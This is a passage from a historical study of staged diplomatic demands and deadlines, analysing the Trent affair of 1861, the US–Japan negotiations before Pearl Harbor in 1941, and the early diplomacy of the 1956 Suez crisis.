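In December 1861 the British government demanded that the United States hand over four prisoners, and it set a deadline that very few people in Washington knew about. Lord Lyons, the British minister in Washington, first raised the matter with the American secretary of state, William Seward, in conversation. He then lent Seward a copy of the demand in confidence, and formally delivered the demand four days later. The case shows how staging works when the state making a demand hopes it will be accepted, as Britain did.

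### The seizure

During the first year of the American Civil War, the Confederacy sent James Mason to Britain and John Slidell to France to seek recognition as an independent state. They slipped through the Union blockade to Cuba and sailed from Havana on 7 November in a British mail steamer, the *Trent*. The next day Captain Charles Wilkes of the USS *San Jacinto* stopped the steamer with a shot across its bows, and his men carried off the two envoys and their secretaries. According to a chapter by the historian E. D. Adams, reproduced on the site Historion, Wilkes had heard of the envoys' travel plans while in Havana harbour and decided to intercept them without orders.

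The Northern press was delighted. The war was going badly, and many Americans also enjoyed seeing a British ship searched at sea, as the Royal Navy had once searched theirs. The navy secretary congratulated Wilkes, and on 2 December members of Congress voted to thank him.

The news reached the British government on 27 November. An American living in London wrote to Seward that 999 people in a thousand would vote for immediate war. The foreign secretary, Earl Russell, and several of his colleagues saw the seizure as the latest in a series of unfriendly acts by Seward.

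Britain's legal case was weaker than the anger suggested. The government's lawyers had already considered the question on 11 November, when ministers feared that an American warship at Southampton might try something similar. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, understood them to say that Britain's own principles allowed the Americans to take the envoys off a mail steamer, or to take the whole ship to New York for trial. After the seizure, the law officers objected that Wilkes had judged the case himself instead of bringing the *Trent* into port for a court to judge. They later also held that the envoys could not be contraband, because the ship was sailing to a neutral port. The legal advice thus became more favourable to Britain as the weeks passed, but the government did not argue the law in its demand.

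### What London sent

The cabinet agreed on a draft at the end of November and submitted it to Queen Victoria. Her husband, Prince Albert, thought the wording too peremptory and proposed changes. In the revised text, Russell wrote that his government was willing to believe that Wilkes had acted without authority or had misunderstood his instructions. He trusted that the United States would offer redress "of its own accord" by releasing the four men to Lyons and making "a suitable apology". Lyons was to propose these terms only if Seward did not offer them first.

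Russell set the deadline in a second dispatch of 30 November 1861, addressed to Lyons alone. If Seward asked for time, Lyons could give him up to seven days. If Seward then gave no answer, or any answer except compliance, Lyons was to leave Washington with his whole staff and the archives. But if Lyons thought the Americans had "substantially complied", he could stay at his post and let London decide.

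In a private letter of 1 December, reprinted in Lord Newton's biography of Lyons (on Project Gutenberg), Russell told Lyons how to present the dispatch. Lyons should go to his first meeting with Seward without it, prepare him for it, and ask him to settle a course with President Lincoln. At the second meeting he should read it aloud. If Seward asked what would follow a refusal, Lyons should avoid anything like a threat and say that he wished to leave the Americans free to choose. Russell wrote that the cabinet would be "rather easy about the apology", but that no apology would be enough without the release of the prisoners. Lyons could hold the dispatch back for a day or two, because the French foreign minister, Édouard Thouvenel, had promised to write to Washington in Britain's support.

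This was a mild form of staged conditional demand. Britain asked for the same two things at every step, and only the formality and the pressure increased. It was also a tacit ultimatum on paper, because Seward's official copy would contain neither the deadline nor the order to leave.

### Nine days in Washington

The messenger reached Lyons at 11:30 p.m. on 18 December. Lyons called on Seward the next afternoon and, according to his dispatch of that day, told him he had come without "any written paper at all in my hand". He described the redress Britain wanted and said he hoped the Americans would offer it themselves. Seward asked for a day to think and to consult Lincoln.

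Lyons described the rest of the conversation in a private letter to Russell. Seward asked informally whether Lyons's instructions set a time limit. Lyons was reluctant to answer but told him in confidence that it was seven days. Seward then asked to see the dispatch, since so much depended on its wording. Official delivery would start the seven days, so they agreed that Lyons would lend it privately and that only Seward and Lincoln would know.

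Seward read it and came to see Lyons almost at once. He was pleased to find it courteous, but he also asked what would happen if he replied within the seven days with a refusal or a proposal to discuss the matter. Lyons answered that he could accept neither. Russell had told him to abstain from anything like menace, and Lyons believed he had done so. He wrote that he had avoided any menace that might stop the Americans from yielding, while doing "the only thing which will make them yield if they ever do".

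The secrecy made it easier for Seward to give way, as Kurizaki's argument would suggest, and it also helped him inside his own government. Lyons believed that Seward had joined the peace side of the cabinet, and wanted to give him time to persuade Lincoln before the other cabinet members saw the demand.

On Saturday 21 December Lyons returned to read the dispatch officially. Seward said he had not yet mastered the question and asked to wait until Monday. Lyons reported on 23 December that he had agreed on condition that Seward receive him early enough on Monday for the result to go out with that afternoon's messenger. He read the dispatch to Seward on Monday morning and left a copy. The seven days began then and would end on 30 December.

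Lincoln's cabinet met on Christmas morning. Senator Charles Sumner attended and read out letters from two British friends of the Union, John Bright and Richard Cobden, who urged the Americans to give way. Thouvenel's promised dispatch arrived that day. The French minister in Washington, Henri Mercier, took it straight to the State Department and had it sent into the cabinet room, as Lyons reported to Russell two days later. The ministers debated all morning without deciding, but on 26 December they agreed unanimously to release the prisoners.

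Lincoln had at first seemed to think that the United States must keep the captured Confederate envoys. In an anecdote repeated in Civil War Months' *They Will Be Cheerfully Liberated* (2021), he told Seward after the cabinet meeting that he had tried to make an argument for keeping them and could not find one that satisfied him.

### A yes without an apology

Lyons received Seward's reply on 27 December. It was extremely long, and Seward wrote much of it for American readers. He argued that the envoys were contraband and that Wilkes had been entitled to capture them, but that Wilkes should have brought the *Trent* into port for trial. The prisoners would therefore be "cheerfully liberated", though Seward did not apologise.

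Seward did, however, use the opening that the revised British dispatch had left him. He wrote that Britain had "rightly conjectured" that Wilkes acted without instructions, in a passage reprinted in Teaching American History's *The National Interest and the Trent Case*.

Some writers therefore give Albert much of the credit for the peace. Sir John Wheeler-Bennett gave *The Trent Affair* the subtitle *How the Prince Consort Saved the United States*. The revision certainly made it easier for Seward to agree with Britain in public. But Seward had already told Charles Francis Adams, the American minister in London, that Wilkes acted without instructions. His first dispatch on the seizure, part of which survives in a newspaper at the National Library of New Zealand, is dated 30 November, the same day as Russell's demand. Seward would probably have used this explanation whatever Albert wrote, although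 the cabinet might have been less willing to accept it if the British text had been harsher.

Seward's reply conceded the main point and disputed the rest, which is the kind of partial acceptance that George and Simons warn about. Unlike Berchtold in 1914, Russell had let his minister, Lyons, judge whether the reply met the substance of the demand. Lyons decided that it did and stayed at his post.

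In a dispatch of 10 January 1862, Russell checked the American reply against both demands. The Americans had attached no conditions to the release, had denied giving Wilkes any orders, and had not tried to justify what he did. Russell accepted this in place of an apology. He left his disagreements with Seward's legal reasoning for a letter of 23 January, when they could no longer endanger the settlement.

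### Expecting a refusal without wanting one

Several British officials thought the Americans would refuse. Edmund Hammond, the senior permanent official at the Foreign Office, predicted that they would never give way, because the humiliation would be too great. On 19 December Lyons thought acceptance possible but unlikely. Eight days later, after receiving the reply, he wrote that he "was sure from the first that they would give in" if they could be convinced that the alternative was war, but his earlier letter is better evidence of what he expected.

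But the evidence does not suggest that the British government wanted a refusal. Russell told Lyons on 7 December that Britain would be satisfied if it got the prisoners back. On 19 December he instructed Lyons to accept an explanation instead of an apology. A government looking for a pretext would have had no reason to make its terms easier to meet.

Lyons was less gentle than his manner suggested. He wanted the Americans to accept the demand, but he did not want to put off the confrontation. He wrote on 23 December that they needed a lesson, and that either surrender or war would teach it. He most feared an inconclusive break in relations, which he thought would convince them that Britain would never fight.

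Russell was more open to it. On 16 December he told Palmerston that if the Americans sent a reasoned refusal, Britain should ask once more before going to war. Four days later he suggested that Parliament could meet on 6 February to consider a refusal. The seven-day deadline therefore set when Lyons would leave Washington, and Russell expected at least several more weeks before any declaration of war.

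### What the waiting changed

Opinion cooled on both sides. *The Times* of London was noticeably less hostile by 10 December, and British ministers worried increasingly that a war would make them allies of a slaveholding state. Americans began to doubt that the seizure was legal or wise, and financial markets fell sharply when news of the British reaction arrived on 13 December.

The delay also gave news of British preparations time to arrive. London had ordered 8,000 men to Canada, and on 19 December Lyons hoped the next ship would bring news of such measures. On 22 December, the day before Lyons formally delivered the demand, a telegram from New York reported that Britain was hiring steamers to carry troops across the Atlantic.

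The reinforcements probably did more to convince the Americans than to improve Britain's chances in a war. In December Russell still considered Canada indefensible and thought the Americans might invade with 40,000 or 50,000 men. He also saw an advantage in attacking early, since the Royal Navy could then break the blockade of the South and trap American privateers in port. So waiting had military drawbacks for Britain as well as benefits.

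The informal steps added only a few days, but those days may have mattered. If Lyons had delivered the dispatch officially on 19 December, the seven days would have ended on the 26th. The French dispatch arrived on the 25th, the cabinet agreed on the 26th, and Lyons got his answer on the 27th. An earlier deadline might have made the cabinet meet sooner, though, so the extra time may not have been necessary.

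### Slow mail and the peace

Slow communication across the Atlantic is a common explanation for why Britain and the United States avoided war. The telegraph cable between them was not working, so every message went by ship, and London could not expect any American response to its demand for at least three weeks. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Trent Affair* calls this delay critical to preventing a conflict.

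There is good evidence for this view. If a transatlantic cable had been working, the British demand could have reached Washington at the beginning of December, while members of Congress were voting to thank Wilkes. E. D. Adams thinks the American cabinet would probably have rejected an immediate proposal from Seward to release the prisoners. Four days of private conversation could hardly have changed the cabinet's mind.

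But a cable would have carried reassuring news too. Before it finished its demand, London might have learned that Wilkes had acted without orders. As it was, Charles Francis Adams could not officially assure Russell of this until 19 December. Russell's decision that day to accept an explanation instead of an apology reached Lyons after the crisis was over.

Slow mail may also have helped by hiding how flexible London had become. When Charles Francis Adams asked whether war would follow if Lyons left Washington, Russell told him that the government had not decided. With a transatlantic cable, Seward could have learned this within a day or so. Instead he had to rely on Lyons, who told him that Britain would accept neither a refusal nor a discussion. Lyons wrote on 23 December that the Americans would concede nothing if they thought they risked only a break in diplomatic relations.

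The slow mail probably did more than the staging to cool tempers. It does not explain how Seward learned, without a public threat, that the demand was serious; Lyons used his private warning to tell him. Lyons himself, however, wrote on 31 December that the real cause of the American decision was "nothing more nor less than the military preparations made in England".

Those preparations were public, so keeping the deadline private could only partly protect American pride. E. D. Adams found that the demand caused less lasting anger in the United States than the troop movements and the tone of the British press. Americans knew they had yielded to a threat, and they resented it long after the envoys reached England on 30 January.

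## The United States and Japan, 1941: a truce proposal that was dropped

In the *Trent* affair, several weeks of waiting made war less attractive to both governments. In the autumn of 1941, however, waiting helped the United States and hurt Japan, and military planners in both capitals knew it. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, drafted a three-month truce that would have given the American army and navy time to reinforce the Philippines. On 26 November he decided not to offer it, and eleven days later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

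### Oil and aircraft

Japan had been at war in China since 1937. In July 1941 it moved into southern French Indochina, partly to frighten the Netherlands East Indies into selling it oil. The United States and Britain froze Japanese assets on 26 July, and an oil embargo followed. This response surprised Japan's leaders, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*. Rear Admiral Tomioka, a former head of operations at Imperial General Headquarters, compiled this history from official documents and private records. The commentary therefore comes from a participant, but the history also reproduces conference decisions from the time.

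Japan had 8.4 million tons of oil in storage at home. On 30 October Teiichi Suzuki, the head of its Planning Board, told a Liaison Conference of ministers and military chiefs that if war began in early December, Japan would have to capture the southern oil fields within four or five months. Even then, stocks would fall to 2.55 million tons after one year and 150,000 after two. If war began in March, Japan would run short of oil by the middle of the second year and be unable to go on fighting.

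The conference's military conclusions, preserved in *Appendix No 2*, also gave reasons against delay. Allied air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Netherlands East Indies had grown by just over 10 percent in two months. Eleven new air bases were due to be finished early in the new year, and the garrisons in the Philippines and Malaya were growing by about 4,000 men a month. The high command concluded that a delay until March would make offensive operations "absolutely impossible". A separate study of foreign relations favoured March because the war in Europe was expected to have weakened both the Soviet Union and Britain by then. The conference nevertheless decided that war should begin in early December at the latest.

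American planners had chosen the same month for the opposite reason. On 3 November the army's War Plans Division advised against putting strong pressure on Japan before mid-December, when the air force in the Philippines would start to threaten Japanese operations. It preferred to wait until February or March, when that force would reach its planned strength. The congressional committee that investigated Pearl Harbor reprinted this advice in its *Review of the diplomatic conversations between the United States and Japan*, along with many intercepted Japanese cables.

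Each side also understood what the other gained or lost by waiting. Japan's Liaison Conference believed that Washington was prolonging the talks until its forces were ready. In early November Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, told President Roosevelt that gaining time had worked brilliantly so far, but that the embargo was forcing Japan to choose between peace and war.

### Proposals A and B

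Japan had already let one deadline pass. On 6 September an Imperial Conference, a formal meeting in the Emperor's presence, resolved to prepare for war and to decide to go to war if diplomacy showed little promise by early October. When the time came, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye wanted to keep negotiating, but War Minister Hideki Tojo did not. Konoye resigned on 16 October and Tojo succeeded him.

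*Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* describes three courses that the new cabinet considered: negotiating and accepting the consequences if the talks failed, going to war at once, or negotiating while preparing to fight. The cabinet chose the third. On 5 November another Imperial Conference set the start of the war for the beginning of December, unless the talks succeeded by midnight at the end of November.

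The conference also approved two proposals for Washington. According to *The 7th Imperial Conference*, from the Japanese historical archive JACAR, Japan would present Proposal A first, and Proposal B only if the Americans did not accept A.

Proposal A was meant as a general settlement. After making peace with China, Japan would keep troops in parts of North China and Mongolia and on Hainan for about 25 years, and withdraw the rest within two years. Japan would leave Indochina once the war in China was over. It would accept equal trading rights in China if the same principle applied throughout the world, and would decide for itself what its alliance with Germany and Italy required.

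Proposal B was a stopgap. Neither country would advance by force into Southeast Asia or the South Pacific, and Japan could offer to move its troops from southern to northern Indochina. The United States would restore trade, sell Japan oil, help it get supplies from the Netherlands East Indies, and do nothing to hinder peace between Japan and China. Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo's cables show that this last clause meant an end to American aid for Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader. Richard Casey (1941), the Australian minister in Washington, cabled home a copy of the text in which Japan would withdraw completely from Indochina only after a peace with China or a wider settlement in the Pacific.

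The Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, presented Proposal A on 7 November and Proposal B on 20 November, after a special envoy, Saburo Kurusu, had joined him. The Liaison Conference had seen no hope of getting Japan's demands met quickly, so Tokyo had reason to expect a refusal, but it does not seem to have wanted one. Togo described Proposal B as a last effort to prevent something from happening, and the 5 November decision provided for calling off the war if the talks succeeded.

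On 5 November Togo told Nomura to get an agreement signed by the 25th without letting the Americans think there was a time limit. A later cable moved the date to 29 November and added, "After that things are automatically going to happen." American codebreakers had translated it by 22 November, so Hull learned of the deadline Togo had tried to hide, whereas Lord Lyons had told Seward his deadline in confidence. Hull did not know that Tokyo had ordered a naval force to move to its waiting area for an attack on Pearl Harbor.

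### A truce for three months

Roosevelt had been looking for ways to gain time since early November. On the 6th he told his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, that he might propose a six-month truce with no movement of armaments. He sketched a similar six-month bargain in an undated pencilled note. The United States would supply "some oil and rice now—more later", and Japan would send no more troops to Indochina, the Manchurian border or anywhere to the south.

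The State Department then drafted a *modus vivendi*, a temporary arrangement that would leave the main dispute unsettled. The 22 November version, printed in the official series *Foreign Relations of the United States* as *Draft of Proposed “Modus Vivendi” With Japan*, called for Japan to leave southern Indochina and keep no more than 25,000 men in the north. The United States would unfreeze Japanese assets but keep its export controls.

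In the final draft of 25 November, the United States offered less than it had in earlier drafts. Japan could buy food, medicine and up to $600,000 worth of raw cotton a month. It could also receive monthly oil shipments, but only for civilian needs such as fishing, heating and lighting. The truce would last three months, and the two governments could then discuss extending it.

Hull did not expect Japan to accept. On 22 November he told the British, Chinese, Dutch and Australian envoys that there was "probably not one chance in three" that it would. Stimson, who saw the final draft on the 25th, thought it had no chance because it offered so little trade. Roosevelt told Churchill that he was not very hopeful.

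The proposal had some value even if Japan refused it. On 11 November the State Department's Far Eastern Division had suggested an earlier stopgap, noting that merely discussing it might keep the talks going until conditions improved. Hull later testified that an offer of this kind would also "expose Japan's bad faith if it did not accept". The draft truce was therefore close to a demand expected to be refused, meant to gain time and support. The evidence for the aim of gaining time is stronger, because the department recorded it in 1941, while Hull's remark comes from after the war.

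But Hull would also have welcomed Japan's acceptance. He told the envoys on 24 November that all five countries would gain from having Japan committed to peace for three months while they continued their preparations. He said he was pursuing the truce mainly because the heads of the army and navy kept telling him they needed time.

General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, had said on 3 November that until powerful forces were in place, it would take "some very clever diplomacy to save the situation". He suggested minor concessions, perhaps including some oil, that would let Japan save face. On 21 November the head of War Plans told Hull that even a temporary peace would let the army complete its defences in the Philippines. When Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, went over the draft with Hull on the 24th, Marshall said that 25,000 Japanese troops in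 Indochina would not be a menace.

### Why Hull dropped it

The Chinese government had the most to lose from the truce, and Hull was slow to tell it. Hull's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1941) shows that on 18 November he described a possible temporary arrangement to the British minister, but left it out when he briefed the Chinese ambassador, Hu Shih, a few minutes later. Hu Shih saw the American terms on the 22nd. The draft would not stop Japan from advancing further inside China, and on the 24th Hu Shih asked Hull to limit the Japanese force in Indochina to 5,000 men. Casey reported that some of those who discussed the draft also worried that naming any number might seem to condone the troops' presence. The final draft left out the figure of 25,000 and limited the force to its size on 26 July.

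Chiang objected to relaxing the embargo as well as to the number. He cabled that if the United States relaxed it, or if people even came to believe that it would, Chinese morale would collapse and the army with it. His brother-in-law, T. V. Soong, passed this message to Stimson and to the secretary of the navy, Frank Knox. Chiang's American adviser, Owen Lattimore, told the White House that he had never seen him so agitated. Hull was annoyed and pointed out to Hu Shih that Chiang had recently begged for help against an attack from Indochina, and that the truce would remove this danger for 90 days.

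The British wanted tougher terms but did not reject the truce. Their foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, left the decision to Hull and suggested that any counteroffer demand a complete withdrawal from Indochina and give Japan no oil. Churchill asked whether Chiang was getting "a very thin diet", and warned that a Chinese collapse would greatly increase the danger to Britain and America. The Dutch government said it would support the truce.

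Early on 26 November Hull told Stimson by telephone that he had almost decided to drop the truce proposal, and mentioned the Chinese objections. Stimson then called Roosevelt about a Japanese troop convoy that American intelligence had spotted south of Formosa. The president "fairly blew up", according to Stimson's notes, and said it changed the whole situation. The convoy may have made it easier for Roosevelt to agree to Hull's recommendation later that day, but it does not explain why Hull was already inclined to drop the proposal. Army intelligence officers considered the convoy a more or less normal movement, since Japan had told the French authorities weeks earlier that it would send more troops.

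In his memorandum to Roosevelt that day, Hull cited Chinese opposition, the half-hearted support or outright opposition of the other allies, and the likely public reaction. He wrote that he still believed in the truce. The Dutch had backed him, so he overstated his isolation. After the war he emphasised that Japan was unlikely to accept, and called the goods on offer "a little chicken feed". But he had already known on 22 November that the odds were poor, and had kept working on the draft. The strength of the Chinese reaction was new, so it probably mattered more.

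Hull's explanation was not fully tested. The historian Charles Beard complained that the Republican minority at the congressional hearings could not question Hull in person because of his health. Beard also complained that several of the administration's moves towards Japan remained obscure. On the day of the decision, Casey cabled that neither he nor the British ambassador could find out what had happened.

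Even after Hull had given up on the truce, Marshall and Stark told Roosevelt in a memorandum dated 27 November that gaining time was now the most essential thing. They wanted 21,000 troops, due to sail by 8 December, to reach the Philippines before any fighting began.

### The Ten-Point note

On the afternoon of 26 November Hull handed Nomura and Kurusu a ten-point outline of a general settlement, now often called the Hull note. His department had written it to accompany the truce proposal, but he delivered it on its own.

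| Issue | Proposal B, 20 November | Draft truce, 25 November | Ten-Point note, 26 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indochina | Japan moves its troops to the north and leaves after a peace | Japan leaves the south and reduces its total force | Japan leaves entirely |
| China | The United States stops aiding Chiang | Any talks between Japan and China follow peaceful principles | Japan withdraws all its forces and supports no government except Chiang's |
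| Trade and oil | Full trade resumes and Japan gets oil | Limited trade, with oil for civilian use | Both sides unfreeze funds and negotiate a trade agreement |
| Duration | Until a wider peace | Three months, renewable | Permanent |

Under the note's proposed terms, neither government would interpret a treaty with another country in a way that conflicted with peace in the Pacific. This was aimed at Japan's alliance with Germany and Italy. The note was vague about Manchuria, which Japan had controlled since the early 1930s. The 22 November draft had excluded Manchuria from the withdrawal, but the final text referred only to "China".

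Japan's leaders treated the note as an ultimatum, but Hull denied that it was one. He had marked it "Tentative and Without Commitment", and later testified that it restated long-held American principles and left either side free to suggest something else. The note contained no deadline and no threat, so its text does not meet George's definition of an ultimatum.

The circumstances are less favourable to Hull. The embargo remained in force, and Japan's falling oil stocks limited how long it could negotiate, much as dwindling supplies had limited the French troops in the Aosta Valley. Hull knew this, and he knew of Japan's 29 November deadline. The State Department's *Memorandum Regarding a Conversation Between the Secretary of State, the Japanese Ambassador* (1941) records that Kurusu asked whether this was the reply to Japan's request for a *modus vivendi*. Hull answered that public confusion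 in both countries had made such a reply necessary. Kurusu said that Tokyo might take it as the end of the talks. The next morning Hull told Stimson that he had washed his hands of the matter and that it was now up to the army and navy. His reply formally left room for further talks, but he did not expect Japan to pursue them.

In *Testimony by Prime Minister Tojo before the International Military Tribunal*, Tojo said that Japan's leaders were "dumbfounded" by the severity of the American terms. He was on trial and had every reason to blame Washington. But Nomura had used the same word about himself and Kurusu in his cable of 26 November, so at least some of the surprise was genuine.

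The note did not necessarily cause the war. Earlier that day, before they saw the note, the ambassadors had cabled Tokyo that their "failure and humiliation are complete", because the Americans would not accept Proposal B as a whole. Under the decision of 5 November, any failure to agree in time would have led to war. The note may have helped to unite the cabinet behind that decision. On 1 December, according to JACAR's *The 8th Imperial Conference*, the government ruled out a breakthrough and formally decided on war. It kept pretending to negotiate until the attack.

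Proposal B was closer to an ultimatum than Hull's note was, because it had a deadline and Japan had decided what would follow. Yet Togo tried to conceal both, so the proposal could not pressure the Americans as an ultimatum is meant to. They learned how little time they had only by reading his cables.

### Could the truce have held?

Several facts suggest that Japan might have accepted some kind of truce. Kurusu asked about a *modus vivendi* when he received the note, and Nomura told Roosevelt the next day that he was disappointed not to have one. Both sides accepted that Japan would move its troops out of southern Indochina. The British ambassador in Tokyo, Robert Craigie, had warned in October that it would be foolish to miss the chance of an agreement by being too cautious, and Eden thought Proposal B was an opening bid.

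Togo's cables, however, make it look unlikely that Japan would have accepted Hull's draft. On 24 November he told Nomura that restoring the trade conditions from before the freeze was not enough, and that the United States had to stop aiding Chiang. Two days later he asked for four million tons of American oil a year, nearly half of Japan's home stockpile. Hull's draft did not name a quantity, but an American admiral had assured Hull that the oil he had in mind would not noticeably help Japan's military preparations. The truce would have done little to slow Japan's decline, and it would have ended around the beginning of March, when the Japanese high command expected to have lost its chance to attack.

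Japan was the declining state in the commitment problem, so it would probably have needed more than Hull's draft offered in return for waiting. Marshall's suggestion of some concessions on oil and Roosevelt's pencilled plan to supply more of it later would both have improved the offer to Japan. A larger offer would have had a better chance in Tokyo, but it would also have strengthened the Chinese objections.

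If Japan had accepted anyway, the truce might well have lasted its three months, and perhaps longer. The Liaison Conference had assumed that Germany would defeat the Soviet Union, but the Soviet army began a counteroffensive outside Moscow on 5 December, and by March the Japanese government would have had good reason to doubt that assumption. Japan's military position would also have been worse, and both changes would have made a later attack harder to justify.

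But the Japanese military would first have had to give up its deadline. Tomioka blamed the high command's insistence on an October deadline for making war inevitable. His judgement carries some weight because he had planned operations for that same high command. The generals and admirals could not know what would happen outside Moscow, but they had calculated what they would lose by waiting three months. They would probably have opposed the truce for the same reason that Marshall and Stark wanted it.

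## Suez, 1956: proposals to delay an allies' war, and an ultimatum to start it

In 1956 Britain and France were preparing for a war with Egypt that their ally, the United States, opposed. In 1941 Hull had dropped a truce proposal that some American allies disliked, but President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, supported one proposal after another for Egypt to accept or refuse. Britain and France held off for eleven weeks, then joined Israel in a secret plan to send Egypt an ultimatum it could not accept.

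### The canal company

On 26 July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company. A week earlier the United States had withdrawn its offer to help pay for a dam at Aswan, and Nasser said he would use the canal's revenue to build it. The company had its headquarters in Paris, and the British government owned 44 percent of the shares. Its concession had only twelve years left, and Egypt offered to compensate the shareholders. The Egyptian Mission to the United Nations argued that the company had always been Egyptian, and promised that Egypt would honour the Convention of 1888, which guaranteed ships free passage.

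Britain and France had larger worries than the shares. *Divided We Stand*, Scott Lucas's thesis on the crisis, describes the pressure on the British prime minister, Anthony Eden. Newspapers called him weak, the intelligence service MI6 told him that Nasser was a Soviet puppet, and his chancellor, Harold Macmillan, believed that Britain had to defeat Egypt to remain a global power. The French government wanted to overthrow Nasser because he supported the rebels in Algeria.

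*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957, Suez Crisis* (1990), published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, contains many of the private conversations between Eisenhower and Dulles. On 29 July they agreed by telephone to play down the use of force "at this juncture". But Dulles also noted in his *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation Between the President in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania …* that the United States should be ready to use force if necessary to keep the canal open, and he hoped for broad international support in that case.

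The Americans also wanted to weaken Nasser. According to Lucas, they refused to join the military planning but worked with Britain on a political, economic and psychological campaign to overthrow the Egyptian government. The allies therefore had some reason to think Washington objected mainly to their timing.

### Five steps in 79 days

The table lists the diplomatic steps that followed. The day counts start from the end of the previous step, or from 26 July for the first.

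| Step | Ended | Days added | What Egypt had to accept | Egypt's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First London conference | 23 August | 28 | An international board to run the canal | Egypt stayed away |
| Menzies mission to Cairo | 9 September | 17 | The same plan | Refusal |
| Plan for a Users' Association | 18 September | 9 | Canal users hire the pilots, collect the dues and pay Egypt a share | Refusal |
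| Second London conference | 21 September | 3 | A looser version of the association | Egypt took no part |
| Security Council debate | 13 October | 22 | Six principles for a settlement | Acceptance |

Before the first conference met, the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, discussed the plans with the French foreign minister, Christian Pineau, and the American diplomat Robert Murphy. He warned them of the danger of "going from conference to conference" while Nasser collected the canal dues and consolidated his position, according to a British record that CVCE (2015) has put online.

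Eighteen of the 22 governments at the first conference supported the plan for an international board. Before the conference, on 12 August, Dulles had said that Nasser might reject a reasonable offer from it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, White House, Washington, August 12, 1956*. If Britain and France then felt they had to go to war, he said, the United States should give them moral and economic support. But he did not want them to think that the United States would support just any hasty action.

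The 28 days probably did Britain and France little harm, because they needed most of August to assemble their forces. In his *Message from Anthony Eden to Dwight D. Eisenhower on the Suez Crisis*, dated 27 August, Eden wrote that the preparations were continuing and argued that a firm front made Nasser more likely to give way without a fight. But he expected Nasser's final answer within days, and wrote that Britain should then be able "to act swiftly".

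### The Menzies mission

Robert Menzies, the Australian prime minister, led the five-nation committee that took the eighteen-nation plan to Cairo. He was hardly neutral, and in his *Statement by the Prime Minister in the House of Representatives* (PM Transcripts) he argued that Nasser meant to make the canal a political instrument of Egypt.

The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the President and the Secretary of State* records Dulles telling Eisenhower on 29 August that the British were determined to use force unless Nasser had clearly accepted by about 10 September, because their military plans would have to become irrevocable around then. Dulles doubted that they could keep to this schedule, since it would be very hard for them to break off talks with Nasser on time. He thought they might have to accept an arrangement that protected the canal without damaging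 Nasser's prestige. An appeal to the Security Council might constrain them in the same way.

This is good evidence that Dulles saw how negotiations could prevent the war even without a quick settlement, but it does not show that he wanted Nasser to refuse. At the same meeting Eisenhower asked how he could help get the plan accepted, and that day he issued a public statement supporting it.

Dulles was nevertheless preparing for a refusal. He wrote down his first thoughts on an association of canal users around 2 September, a week before Nasser turned Menzies down, according to notes in the Office of the Historian's *U.S. Involvement in the Suez Committee; the Anderson Mission to Saudi Arabia*. Eisenhower was still looking for something Nasser might accept. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Telephone Conversation Between the President and the Secretary*, from 7 September, he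 suggested that the big powers buy the company's stock and give Egypt 49 percent of it. In a later call that day, Dulles objected that Nasser would first have to cancel the nationalisation, which would be harder for him than accepting the existing plan. In a second transcript of that later call, also published by the Office of the Historian, Dulles said he would like a private channel to Nasser "without double-crossing British & French".

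### "Let them unmount"

That evening, it seems, the two men spoke again. Dulles had just spent a couple of hours with British and French diplomats who wanted to take the dispute to the Security Council. They feared that another government might propose an amendment telling all sides not to use force, and asked whether the United States would help them oppose it. Dulles would not promise to, because the amendment would use the language of the United Nations Charter. Their worry suggests that they wanted the Council's support, or at least a failed appeal to it, before they attacked.

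Eisenhower told Dulles that the allies were trying to make a mistake "from which there was no recall", and stressed the importance of going slowly. Dulles agreed and said that if the two of them could work this out, the British and French would have to "unmount". Eisenhower answered, "Let them unmount." This transcript, also from the Office of the Historian, is the clearest sign that Eisenhower and Dulles wanted the delay itself as well as a settlement.

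They also thought time would work against Nasser. Eisenhower expected Egypt to fail to run the canal or Nasser to commit some act of aggression. Eden believed a long dispute would make Nasser a hero to the Arabs. In a September letter quoted by the History Learning Site, Eisenhower called this "a picture too dark" and replied that the Arabs would rally to Nasser if the West used force too soon.

### The Users' Association

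On 9 September Dulles gave the British his plan for a Suez Canal Users' Association. The member countries would employ their own pilots, collect the dues from their ships and give Egypt an equitable share. The plan could not work for long unless Nasser let those ships through.

Two days later the British ambassador, Roger Makins, told Dulles that Britain and France agreed in principle. They would keep the dispute out of the Security Council for now and take it there immediately if the plan failed. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State*, Dulles said that all would be well if Nasser accepted, but that this was perhaps too optimistic: "we must anticipate that Nasser will refuse to let the ships go through." He preferred not to ask for Nasser's formal acceptance, because Nasser might tolerate the arrangement for a while if he wasn't asked.

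Dulles therefore expected Egypt to refuse the Users' Association, and he said so to the British, whom he was trying to restrain. But he and Eden disagreed about what should follow. Dulles talked to Makins about American loans that would let Britain and France buy oil for dollars if the canal closed to their ships. He wanted users to depend less on the canal in any case. Eden wanted to be free to use force after a refusal. The draft that Dulles gave Makins for Eden's speech to Parliament allowed for both approaches by referring to action through the United Nations and otherwise as circumstances required.

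The difference became public within two days. Eden announced the plan on 12 September. The next day the Egyptian ambassador in Washington reportedly told journalists that imposing it would mean war, as William Rountree noted in his *Memorandum of a Conversation Between the Egyptian Ambassador (Hussein) and the Secretary*. Dulles then said at a press conference that the United States did not intend to shoot its way through the canal, and that American ships would sail round Africa if Egypt turned them back.

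This removed much of the pressure on Nasser to accept the plan. It also meant that if he refused, the United States would not support an attack. A few days later Dulles complained to Eisenhower that Eden's speech had given the association a bad start, but Dulles's own press conference had done as much as the speech to make the plan look harmless.

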